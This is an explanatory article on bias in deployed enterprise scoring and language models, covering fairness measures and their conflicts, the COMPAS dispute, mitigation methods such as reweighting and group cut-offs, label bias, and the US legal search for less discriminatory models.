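# Bias Mitigation, Guardrails and Audit Trails in Deployed Enterprise AI

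## What counts as bias in a company's AI system, and how is it measured?

Bias mitigation, guardrails and audit trails are controls that organisations put on the AI systems they use to make or support decisions about people. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, banks to price loans, hospitals to rank patients, public agencies to flag suspected fraud, and firms of all kinds to answer customers. Such a system is biased when it leaves members of one group worse off than members of another without a good reason. Most people would accept this definition, but it is harder to apply because "worse off" can be measured in several ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

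This section covers two kinds of AI system, scoring models and language models. A scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about a person, such as income or years of experience, and returns a number, usually an estimate of the chance that the person will repay a loan, do a job well or commit fraud. The organisation picks a cut-off score, and people above it get a different outcome from people below it. A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. It may summarise a résumé, advise a loan officer or send a rejection email without human involvement. To compare its outputs across groups, someone first has to turn the text into something countable, such as a yes or no, a salary figure or a refusal.

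The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on real people. A large bank may be both. The affected person is the applicant, borrower or patient, who often sees only the result. An auditor tests the system and reports on it. How much an auditor can find out depends on their access. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) distinguish internal teams, who can inspect the model and its training data, from outside firms with partial access and from researchers who can only send inputs and see the outputs.

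Mitigation changes the data, the model or the decision rule to shrink the gap between groups. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that blocks, changes or escalates an input, an output or an action while the system runs. An audit trail is a record that someone can later use to reconstruct a particular decision.

### Where bias gets in

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes a loop from the state of society to measurement, modelling and action, which feeds back into new data. Bias can enter at almost any stage.

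The employer starts from past records, which cover only some people. If few women applied for engineering jobs, the model has few examples for learning which women did well, so its errors about women will probably be larger. The records also don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

Next, someone has to decide which column in the data counts as success. Managers' ratings, sales and time in post would each rank people differently. The data may also have label bias, which means that the outcomes the model learns from contain errors that differ between groups, because past decisions were unfair or the column is a poor proxy for the real goal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an example from criminal justice. Tools that predict reoffending learn from arrests, but US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according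 to FBI statistics cited in the paper. Many people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have done so without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the data will make that group look more dangerous than it is. An auditor cannot detect this problem by checking the model against the same arrest records.

Deployers often leave protected attributes out of a model's inputs. These are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability on which discrimination law forbids unequal treatment. Leaving them out has limited effect because permitted inputs, such as a postcode or a college, can act as proxies that carry information about them. Stanford University's course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* call the practice easy to check and hard to defend, and use ZIP codes to show why. Weak proxies can also reveal an attribute when combined. *Classification*,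 a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female at the time of writing. That one fact hardly identifies anyone's sex, but a browsing history full of such facts does so quite well. A model without the column for sex can therefore make essentially the same predictions from the other inputs.

Raising the cut-off score lets fewer unsuitable people through but also rejects more suitable ones. Where scores are spread differently in two groups, the same change in the cut-off affects the groups by different amounts. The way people use the output also affects the outcome. A recruiter may follow every low score without opening the file, or override low scores for some candidates and not for others, and examining the model won't reveal either habit.

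Finally, decisions made with one model shape the data for the next. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe a hypothetical legal system that holds everyone whom a tool marks as dangerous and releases everyone else. Nobody then learns what the people in custody would have done, so the tool's mistakes about them never appear in the records. Similarly, an employer that interviews only high scorers never learns how low scorers would have performed.

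### Unequal treatment, unequal results and the paired test

Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, an employer commits disparate treatment if it marks down applications from women. It may cause a disparate impact by requiring five years of unbroken employment from every applicant, if more women than men have taken time out of work and the job does not need an unbroken record.

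Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes can each occur without the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel. Both groups succeed equally often, but the model applies different rules to individuals depending on their group.

Testers usually look for disparate treatment with a paired test. They copy a file, change only the signal of the protected attribute, such as the name on a résumé, and run both versions through the system. They repeat this over hundreds or thousands of files. The test is based on the principle that two people who differ only in a protected characteristic should get the same output, which lecture notes from the University of Toronto trace to law.

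Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the system accepts only the man's version 60 times and only the woman's version 40 times. The acceptance rates differ by only 2 percentage points, but the answer changed with the name in 100 pairs. Some of those changes may be noise, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Running two identical copies of each file shows how often this happens.

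The paired test suits language models, whose input can include names, pronouns and club memberships that a tester can change. It can be badly misleading for a scoring model. If the model has no column for race, the tester has nothing to change, and the model passes even if its postcode column acts as a proxy for race. Finding disparate impact requires comparing outcomes across whole groups.

### The measures

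A hypothetical employer uses a screening model to decide who gets an interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. The share of qualified people in a group is its base rate. This example makes the generous assumption that the employer can tell afterwards who was qualified. In both groups, the model selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. It therefore selects 50 people from group A (40 qualified and 10 unqualified) and 32 from group B (16 qualified and 16 unqualified).

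| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 50/100 = 0.50 | 32/100 = 0.32 |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.32/0.50 = 0.64 |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ qualified | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | unqualified but selected ÷ unqualified | 10/50 = 0.20 | 16/80 = 0.20 |
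| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ selected | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the screen turns away. It equals 1 minus the true positive rate, here 0.20 in both groups. "Positive" means that the system marks someone as having the trait it looks for. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant and a false negative harms them, while the reverse is true in fraud detection or bail.

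Calibration is a property of scores rather than of yes-or-no decisions. In Chouldechova's definition, a score is calibrated if, at every value s, the outcome is equally likely in both groups:

P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, also require the likelihood to match the score. Among people with a score of 0.7, about 70% in each group should have the trait. Calibration is closely related to equal precision, but a system can have one without the other. Precision is calculated across everyone above the cut-off, so if one group's members mostly score just above it while the other's score far above, precision will differ even though each score indicates the same likelihood in both groups.

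The impact ratio has had the most practical influence of these measures because of a US convention called the four-fifths rule. Under 1978 federal guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regarded an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The model above fails at 0.64, while a result of 40 selected against 50 would just pass. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the threshold was never the legal test of discrimination, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". The EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines in December 2026, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports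 that the vote was 2–1 and that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination.

The ratio does not depend on those guidelines. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios, though it sets no minimum. For tools that score candidates instead of giving a yes or no, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers can therefore calculate a ratio without a cut-off score, but if they interview only the top 5%, the disparity in who gets an interview may be very different from the disparity at the median.

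Impact ratios are also unstable when groups are small. If half of group A is selected and 4 of 10 applicants from another group are, the impact ratio is 0.8. If only 3 of those 10 had been selected, it would be 0.6. Ferrara argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed threshold raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. He proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and report the smallest disparity they could have detected with the available data. This matters most for combined groups such as older Black women, from which an employer may have only a handful of applicants.

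### Why the measures conflict

The screening model in the example treats qualified people alike in both groups, and unqualified people too. Its impact ratio and its precision are unequal all the same. The reason is arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Correct selections then make up a share p × TPR of the group, and mistaken selections a share (1 − p) × FPR. So:

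selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

precision = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

With TPR and FPR the same in both groups, p is the only thing left that differs, and it drags the other two quantities with it. Group B has more unqualified applicants, so the same 20% rate of mistakes yields more mistaken selections (16 against 10), out of a smaller total. Chouldechova rearranges the second equation into a form that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

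FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

If precision is equal across groups and p is not, then FPR and TPR cannot both be equal.

In this example, closing the gap between the groups on one measure widens it on others. Suppose the employer wants a selected applicant from group B to be as likely to be qualified as one from group A. Precision in B must rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If the model still selects 16 of the 20 qualified people in B, it can select only 4 of the 80 unqualified, a false positive rate of 0.05 against 0.20 in group A. That makes 20 people selected from B, and the impact ratio drops from 0.64 to 0.40. Suppose instead that the employer wants equal selection rates and selects 50 people from B. Only 20 people in B are qualified, so at least 30 of those selected are unqualified. Precision cannot exceed 0.4, and the false positive rate is at least 0.375.

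Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the trait, and the same average score in both groups for people who lack it. A method can meet all three only if prediction is perfect, meaning the available facts determine who has the trait, or if the two groups have equal base rates. Even with equal base rates, a bad model can violate all three. They also showed that a system that comes close to meeting all three must be close to perfect prediction or equal base rates, so asking for only approximate equality helps little.

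Under Chouldechova's formula, a yes-or-no screen can also have equal precision and equal error rates in both groups if it selects no unqualified people, which is true of few real systems. Precision is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and the true positive rates can be equal even if the screen misses some qualified people in each group.

Equal selection rates are even harder to reconcile with the other measures. In the example, a perfect screen would pick 50 people from A and 20 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.40, which is worse than the flawed model's 0.64. When base rates differ, a system can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates only if it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery does. In its summary of the mathematics, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) states that no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration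 are compatible when base rates are unequal.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these measures is about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The following figures come from the full tallies it gives.

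| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new offence on record within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a raised score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that raised scores had about equal precision for both races, meaning that about the same share of defendants with raised scores reoffended. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated. These claims were all correct, but they relied on different measures of bias. Chouldechova showed that with reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool with equal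 precision had to have unequal error rates. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, while holding precision at the white figure, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap in error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in assembling its two-year data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the precision figures but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.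 However, all of these figures rely on arrest records, and if policing differs by race, nobody knows the true base rates.

### The case for each measure

A deployer whose groups have different base rates has to decide which equality to give up.

An employer can compute selection rates on the day of the decision because they need no outcome data. It doesn't have to wait to learn who was qualified or rely on a label that past discrimination may have corrupted. If group B's base rate of 0.2 in the example reflects managers who underrated group B for years, the impact ratio will show the disadvantage, but the error rates will not, because they treat the managers' ratings as correct. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify in predicting crime. However, selection rates do not measure whether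 the system picks the right people. An employer could raise its impact ratio by choosing members of group B at random, which would do nothing for the qualified ones it had overlooked.

People who favour equal error rates argue from the position of the person the system has misjudged. ProPublica argued in its reply to Northpointe that a tool may serve judges well but look very different to defendants it wrongly classes as future criminals. Kleinberg and colleagues made the more general point that people in one group who lack the predicted trait have done nothing to deserve consistently higher risk scores than people in another group who also lack it. Chouldechova calculated the effect of unequal false positive rates under a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone above the cut-off score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between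 the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the COMPAS rates and penalties twelve months apart, Black defendants who do not reoffend would get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend.

However, an error rate depends on who is in the group. Suppose 80 more people from group B apply to the employer in the example, and all are so clearly unsuited that the model rejects them. The group's false positive rate halves, from 16 in 80 to 16 in 160, even though the standard for applicants has not changed. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, also notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between races. An argument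 for equal error rates by race needs to address whether they should also be equal by sex.

The case for calibration is also easiest to see with sex. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with only 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who reads "high risk" as meaning the same for everyone will be too harsh on women. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that uncalibrated scores give decision-makers a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Such a test improves calibration by taking sex into account, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that two people who differ only in sex should get the same result.

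But calibration alone is weak protection against bias. If the employer gives every applicant in group A a score of 0.5 and every applicant in group B a score of 0.2, both scores are perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.3, however, the employer interviews all of group A and nobody from group B, not even the 20 who are qualified. A lender that prices loans by neighbourhood averages similarly disadvantages creditworthy people in poor districts.

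Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to equalise the error rates and let precision differ. A deployer can do this by setting a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) computes a case with base rates of 50% and 30%, where lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's. Two people with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group, which raises the question of disparate treatment. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions based on them, so both can hold at once. By Chouldechova's formula, though, the precision of those decisions must still differ in all but the exceptional cases.

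The choice of fairness measure depends largely on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, because the harm lies in being missed. For detention, where a mistake locks up someone who would not have offended, it proposes equal false positive rates. For a clinical score that a doctor reads before setting a threshold, it proposes calibration. By that reasoning, an employer's first screen should be judged mainly on the qualified people it turns away, so equal true positive rates would come first, with the impact ratio used to check whether the records of who was qualified are reliable. Going back to human judgement would not avoid the choice, because the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues makes no assumption about how the scores are produced and applies to a panel of experienced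 recruiters as much as to a model.

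## How can bias be reduced in a model that scores people?

A developer can reduce bias before training by changing the data, during training by changing what the model optimises, or after training by changing how scores turn into decisions. All of these require someone to know, or estimate, which group people belong to. US lenders generally lack records of borrowers' race, except for mortgages. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in US lending. Many described estimating race from a borrower's surname and address, a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had set out in a white paper. Lenders have no such method for most other protected attributes, including disability.

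### Changing the data, the training or the cut-off

Reweighting keeps every training record but makes some count for more than others. Take again the hypothetical employer with 100 applicants in group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 are. A model trained on these records will pick up that anything associated with group B goes with being unqualified. To break that link, the developer gives each record a weight:

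weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group and label)

Each applicant's weight is the share of the pool that their combination of group and label would make up if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. Half of all applicants are in group A and 35% of all applicants are qualified, so qualified members of A would make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 of the pool if group and label were unrelated. They actually make up 0.25, so each gets a weight of 0.175 ÷ 0.25 = 0.7.

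| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 50 | 0.70 | 35 |
| A, unqualified | 50 | 1.30 | 65 |
| B, qualified | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| B, unqualified | 80 | 0.81 | 65 |

In the weighted data, 35% of each group is qualified, and a mistake about a qualified person in B counts 1.75 times as much in training as it did before. Resampling has a similar effect and works by deleting or duplicating records. Neither method guarantees a particular result, because neither changes the inputs of future applicants. If those inputs differ between the groups, selection rates may still differ. The developer has to measure the gap again on the finished model, as Amsterdam did with a reweighted model for checking welfare applications.

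A developer who wants more direct control can change the training itself. Training normally searches for the settings that make the model's error as small as possible. The developer can add a penalty, so that the search minimises

error + λ × group gap

where λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting for a smaller gap. Alternatively, the developer can impose a constraint, such as a maximum gap of 5 percentage points, and minimise error within it. The gap can be in selection rates or in error rates, so the developer has to choose a fairness measure first. There is also a technical difficulty. A selection rate is a count of people, which jumps whenever someone crosses the cut-off, whereas most training methods need quantities that change smoothly. Developers therefore usually substitute a smooth approximation. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less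 Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, warn that a model tuned to the approximation may miss reductions in the real gap.

Another approach, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's internal representation, and penalises the first model when the predictions are correct. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel object to all methods that remove group information, because a model left with none must select from each group in proportion to its share of applicants. This disadvantages any group whose applicants are better qualified on average.

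The simplest change after training is to move the cut-off for one group. The employer's model selects 50 people from A and 32 from B, an impact ratio of 0.64. Lowering B's cut-off until 40 people pass would raise the ratio to 0.8. Only 4 of the 68 people rejected from B are qualified, so at least half of the eight additional people selected would be unqualified. Raising A's cut-off until only 40 people pass would also give a ratio of 0.8, but no one else from B would be selected.

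Changing each group's cut-off requires no retraining, so a deployer can do it with a vendor's model it cannot inspect. However, the deployer has to use each applicant's group in the decision, which looks like disparate treatment. Reweighting and training penalties are less open to this objection because they use group membership only when training the model.

Many US lenders are wary even of that. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can use demographics directly when building a model, even to reduce discrimination. The researchers disagree with this reading of the law, but found that it shapes how lenders work. Typically a compliance team holds the demographic data and the model builders never see it. One engineer said builders were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the test results that showed what was wrong. Another lender gives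 its builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data.

### What deleting the protected attribute leaves behind

Leaving out the protected attribute avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but other inputs can still reveal it. Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They converted the text of each application into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and trained a model to guess the applicant's gender from it. The model's AUC was 99.6%. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 50% is no better than guessing. After the researchers used a language model to neutralise names, pronouns, titles and other signs of gender, the AUC was still 81.2%.

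Lenders try to catch proxies by reviewing inputs one at a time. A former regulator described red, yellow and green lists, with red inputs banned and yellow ones needing further analysis. Lenders can find a single input that closely tracks race this way, but the weak signals that Isley and colleagues' model combined will be hard to detect.

Deleting the attribute from the organisation's records is worse than leaving it out of the model's inputs, because nobody can then calculate the weights or check the gap. It makes more sense to keep the attribute for testing and restrict who can see it.

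### When the records are biased

All of these methods treat the recorded labels as correct. Suppose 35 people in group B were qualified, but managers marked 15 of them as unqualified. Reweighting gives extra weight to the 20 marked as qualified, while the other 15 still serve as examples of unqualified people. A penalty on unequal true positive rates doesn't help those 15 either, because the data records them as unqualified. Lowering group B's cut-off far enough may select people like them, but a model trained on the managers' ratings will tend to rank them near the bottom.

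Normally nobody knows how many labels are wrong. To avoid this problem, Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an earlier field experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and had comparable skills and experience, so callback rates should have been about equal without discrimination. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants, compared with 14% of the two older groups combined.

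Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks, as an employer might to automate its first screen, and had each model select the top 16% of applicants. They measured bias as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive figure means the model favoured younger applicants.

With the original data, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The researchers then deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. The new model seemed to favour older applicants slightly when tested against the recorded callbacks, with a gap of −3.1 points, but it favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points when tested against labels corrected for discrimination. The corrected gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, the disparity of about 10%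 that the paper highlights.

To correct the labels, the researchers trained a random forest to estimate each applicant's chance of a callback, once with the applicant's age set to younger and once to older. The difference estimates how much age mattered for that person. They then changed labels in pairs, removing a callback from a younger applicant and giving one to an older applicant, until the two groups had equal callback rates. They aimed to change the labels that age was most likely to have decided.

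Training the random forest on corrected labels reduced its gap from 4.2 points to 1.7 and lowered its AUC by about one point. When the researchers roughly doubled the discrimination in the data, the resampled model's gap rose to 13.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the model trained on corrected labels.

The finding that resampling can hide bias is more convincing than the results for the repair. The researchers used the same method to correct the training and test labels, so the test relied partly on the same assumptions as the repair. The one-point loss of AUC also matters more than it would for a stronger model, because the original random forest's AUC was only about 58%. The printed algorithm selects older applicants for whom age had the smallest estimated effect, the opposite of what the text describes, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.

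The repair is also hard to apply to an employer's own records. In the experiment, the researchers made the age groups equally qualified, so they knew to stop changing labels once callback rates were equal. Real applicant groups may differ in experience or skills, so an employer who equalised their callback rates might correct for discrimination that didn't happen, or correct too little. An employer would get better evidence by sending matched fictitious applications through its own recruiters.

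### Changing the target or the inputs

Sometimes the developer can replace a bad label. The best-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs as a stand-in for future health needs. As Isley and colleagues note, white patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

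In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported racial bias in an algorithm that used predicted costs to pick patients for extra help. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking it against cost records would not have exposed the bias. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to have it predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

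A health system has other measures of need, such as the number of chronic conditions, but an employer or a university may have nothing better than past human judgements. Isley and colleagues propose restricting the model's inputs instead. They reason that a model can reproduce a bias against women only to the extent that its inputs reveal who is a woman.

They tested this on the master's applications, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth and then added bias, raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. They measured a model's bias with a paired test, as the average change in its prediction when they rewrote an application to look male instead of female. For this kind of label bias, they showed that

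bias = baseline bias + 2b × d

where d is how much the rewriting changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. With ordinary embeddings d was 0.912, and the baseline was −0.67, a slight bias against men. At b = 2.5, the formula gives a bias of about 3.9 points in favour of men. If the programme had admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, it would have admitted almost no women.

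The alternative inputs came from a rubric that the researchers drew up with admissions staff. Its 396 items included grades in particular courses, years of work in different sectors and the strength of recommendation letters. A language model scored each application on every item, and a simpler model learned to combine those scores into a prediction. The measured gender bias in the simpler model's predictions was close to zero at every level of b. Of the methods the researchers compared, this one also produced admitted classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores.

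The test favoured the rubric because the bias was artificial and the "true" scores came from admissions officers who based them almost entirely on things the rubric covers. Biased labels can also distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate item. If women do more public service and past assessors underrated women, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. A rubric therefore protects better against disparate treatment than against disparate impact. Writing one also takes a lot of expert time, although staff may benefit from having to agree on what they are looking for.

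### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model that serves the same business purpose about as well but with a smaller disparity between groups. Under US law, a firm that has justified using a model with a disparate impact can still be liable if a plaintiff shows that such an alternative was available.

Alternatives exist because models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. The employer's screen makes 40 mistakes, rejecting 14 qualified applicants and selecting 26 unqualified ones. A different screen could make exactly as many mistakes of each kind while selecting equal numbers from both groups:

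| | Original, A | Original, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 | 38 | 18 |
| Qualified but rejected | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Unqualified but selected | 10 | 16 | 3 | 23 |
| Total selected | 50 | 32 | 41 | 41 |

The alternative raises the impact ratio from 0.64 to 1 with no loss of accuracy. But it makes the previously equal error rates unequal, selecting 29% of unqualified people in group B and only 6% in group A. Whether it is less discriminatory depends on the measure, and the legal literature mostly uses selection rates.

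In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) calculate the score above which closing the gap in selection rates must make a model worse. A model's score is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, with the false positive rate weighted by how serious false positives are. With a weight of 1, the employer's screen scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A perfect screen would score 1 and select 50 people from A and 20 from B. Also selecting 30 of the 130 unqualified applicants, all from B, would equalise its selection rates with the smallest possible drop in score, to 1 − 30/130 = 0.77. So for any screen that scores 0.77 or less, some set of decisions has no gap and scores at least as well.

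This proof undermines the argument that unequal base rates always force a firm to choose between accuracy and equal selection. However, it assumes that someone already knows who is qualified, so it does not show that a model using the employer's actual inputs could achieve both.

#### How firms search

Most of the lenders' staff Black and colleagues interviewed reported using drop-one analysis, in which the firm removes one input, retrains the model, checks accuracy and disparity, then repeats with the next input. Several interviewees considered it inadequate for complex models. A few firms instead train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those within 1–2% of the best performance. They use demographic data only to compare finished models, which at least one firm's lawyers were willing to approve.

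In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that firms should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory version of a model before deploying it. Developers already try many versions to improve accuracy, so comparing their disparities too adds little work. A plaintiff usually has neither the data nor the resources to run this search. It can cover every stage of development, including how the firm defines the problem and fills in missing data. For instance, the independent monitor of the online lender Upstart tried different sets of inputs and settings. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, recommends also comparing different families of model.

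Even retraining the same model with a different random starting point can reduce bias. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, did this thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

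Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule in response to critics of mandatory searches, who object that a firm could always train one more model. The firm decides how much a given reduction in disparity is worth and stops when the expected benefit of another model falls below the cost of training it. After each attempt, their method calculates an upper limit on that benefit, which the firm could show to a court. In their experiments, each model after about the 60th reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, but the training samples were small. Lenders may have millions of records, which makes each model more expensive and probably reduces the variation between models.

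Gillis and colleagues use a more systematic method, which minimises the gap subject to limits on error rather than the reverse. The new model must not reject more good borrowers or approve more bad ones than the lender's current model, apart from a small allowance when the current model is of a different type. A solver searches all linear models, which add up weighted inputs and apply a cut-off. It can find a better model or prove that no linear model meets the conditions on that dataset. A lender could use such a proof in its defence, although a more complex model might still do better.

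The researchers ran 18 tests on three public datasets and found a model with a smaller gap every time. The improvement persisted on new data in 15 tests. In one test, the original model's rejection rate for good borrowers differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with short credit histories and everyone else. The alternative reduced that difference to 3.3 points while rejecting slightly fewer good borrowers and approving slightly fewer bad ones. A short credit history is not a protected attribute, but lenders sometimes use it as a stand-in for one in internal tests.

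#### What a search can't guarantee

Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time. But they also showed that a firm with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the best answer as it liked. If the law counts only meaningful improvements, the difficulty of finding the least discriminatory model doesn't excuse a firm from searching. Gillis and colleagues' solver found the provably best linear model in 14 of its 18 tests, often within minutes.

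Overfitting is a more practical problem. A plaintiff who already has the data can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another, by tailoring it to the people in both. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask how a proposed alternative is likely to perform on new applicants, and should be suspicious if it is much more complex than the firm's model.

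Retraining a model many times and choosing the fairest version can yield only modest gains. In one set of experiments on a dataset for predicting income, choosing the fairest of 100 random forests reduced the gap between groups by about 1 percentage point and slightly improved performance. With decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 points. Retraining produced no reliable improvement on a much smaller German credit dataset. Even on the income data, the random forest that looked fairest during the search was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have been fairer. If courts treat every such rejection as evidence of discrimination, firms will have a reason not to search.

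### How much accuracy should a firm give up?

Some lenders accept no loss of accuracy at all. A vendor told Black and colleagues that modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. One argument for this strictness is that the law requires a firm to give a business justification for a disparity but not to eliminate it. One bank lawyer doubted that lenders have to make decisions that lose money. Some courts have required alternatives to be "equally effective", and in 2020 the US housing department said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs". A small loss of accuracy can also be expensive across many loans.

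Black and colleagues point out in their 2024 article that a firm can rule out almost any alternative model if it can choose the performance measure and insist that the alternative exactly match the original. They cite legal support for accepting some cost. An appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that avoiding extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB proposed alternatives that would have reduced interest revenue. The housing department also changed its position in 2023 and said that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more. One vendor noted that lenders may let a model's performance drop by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet refuse to accept an equal drop to reduce a disparity.

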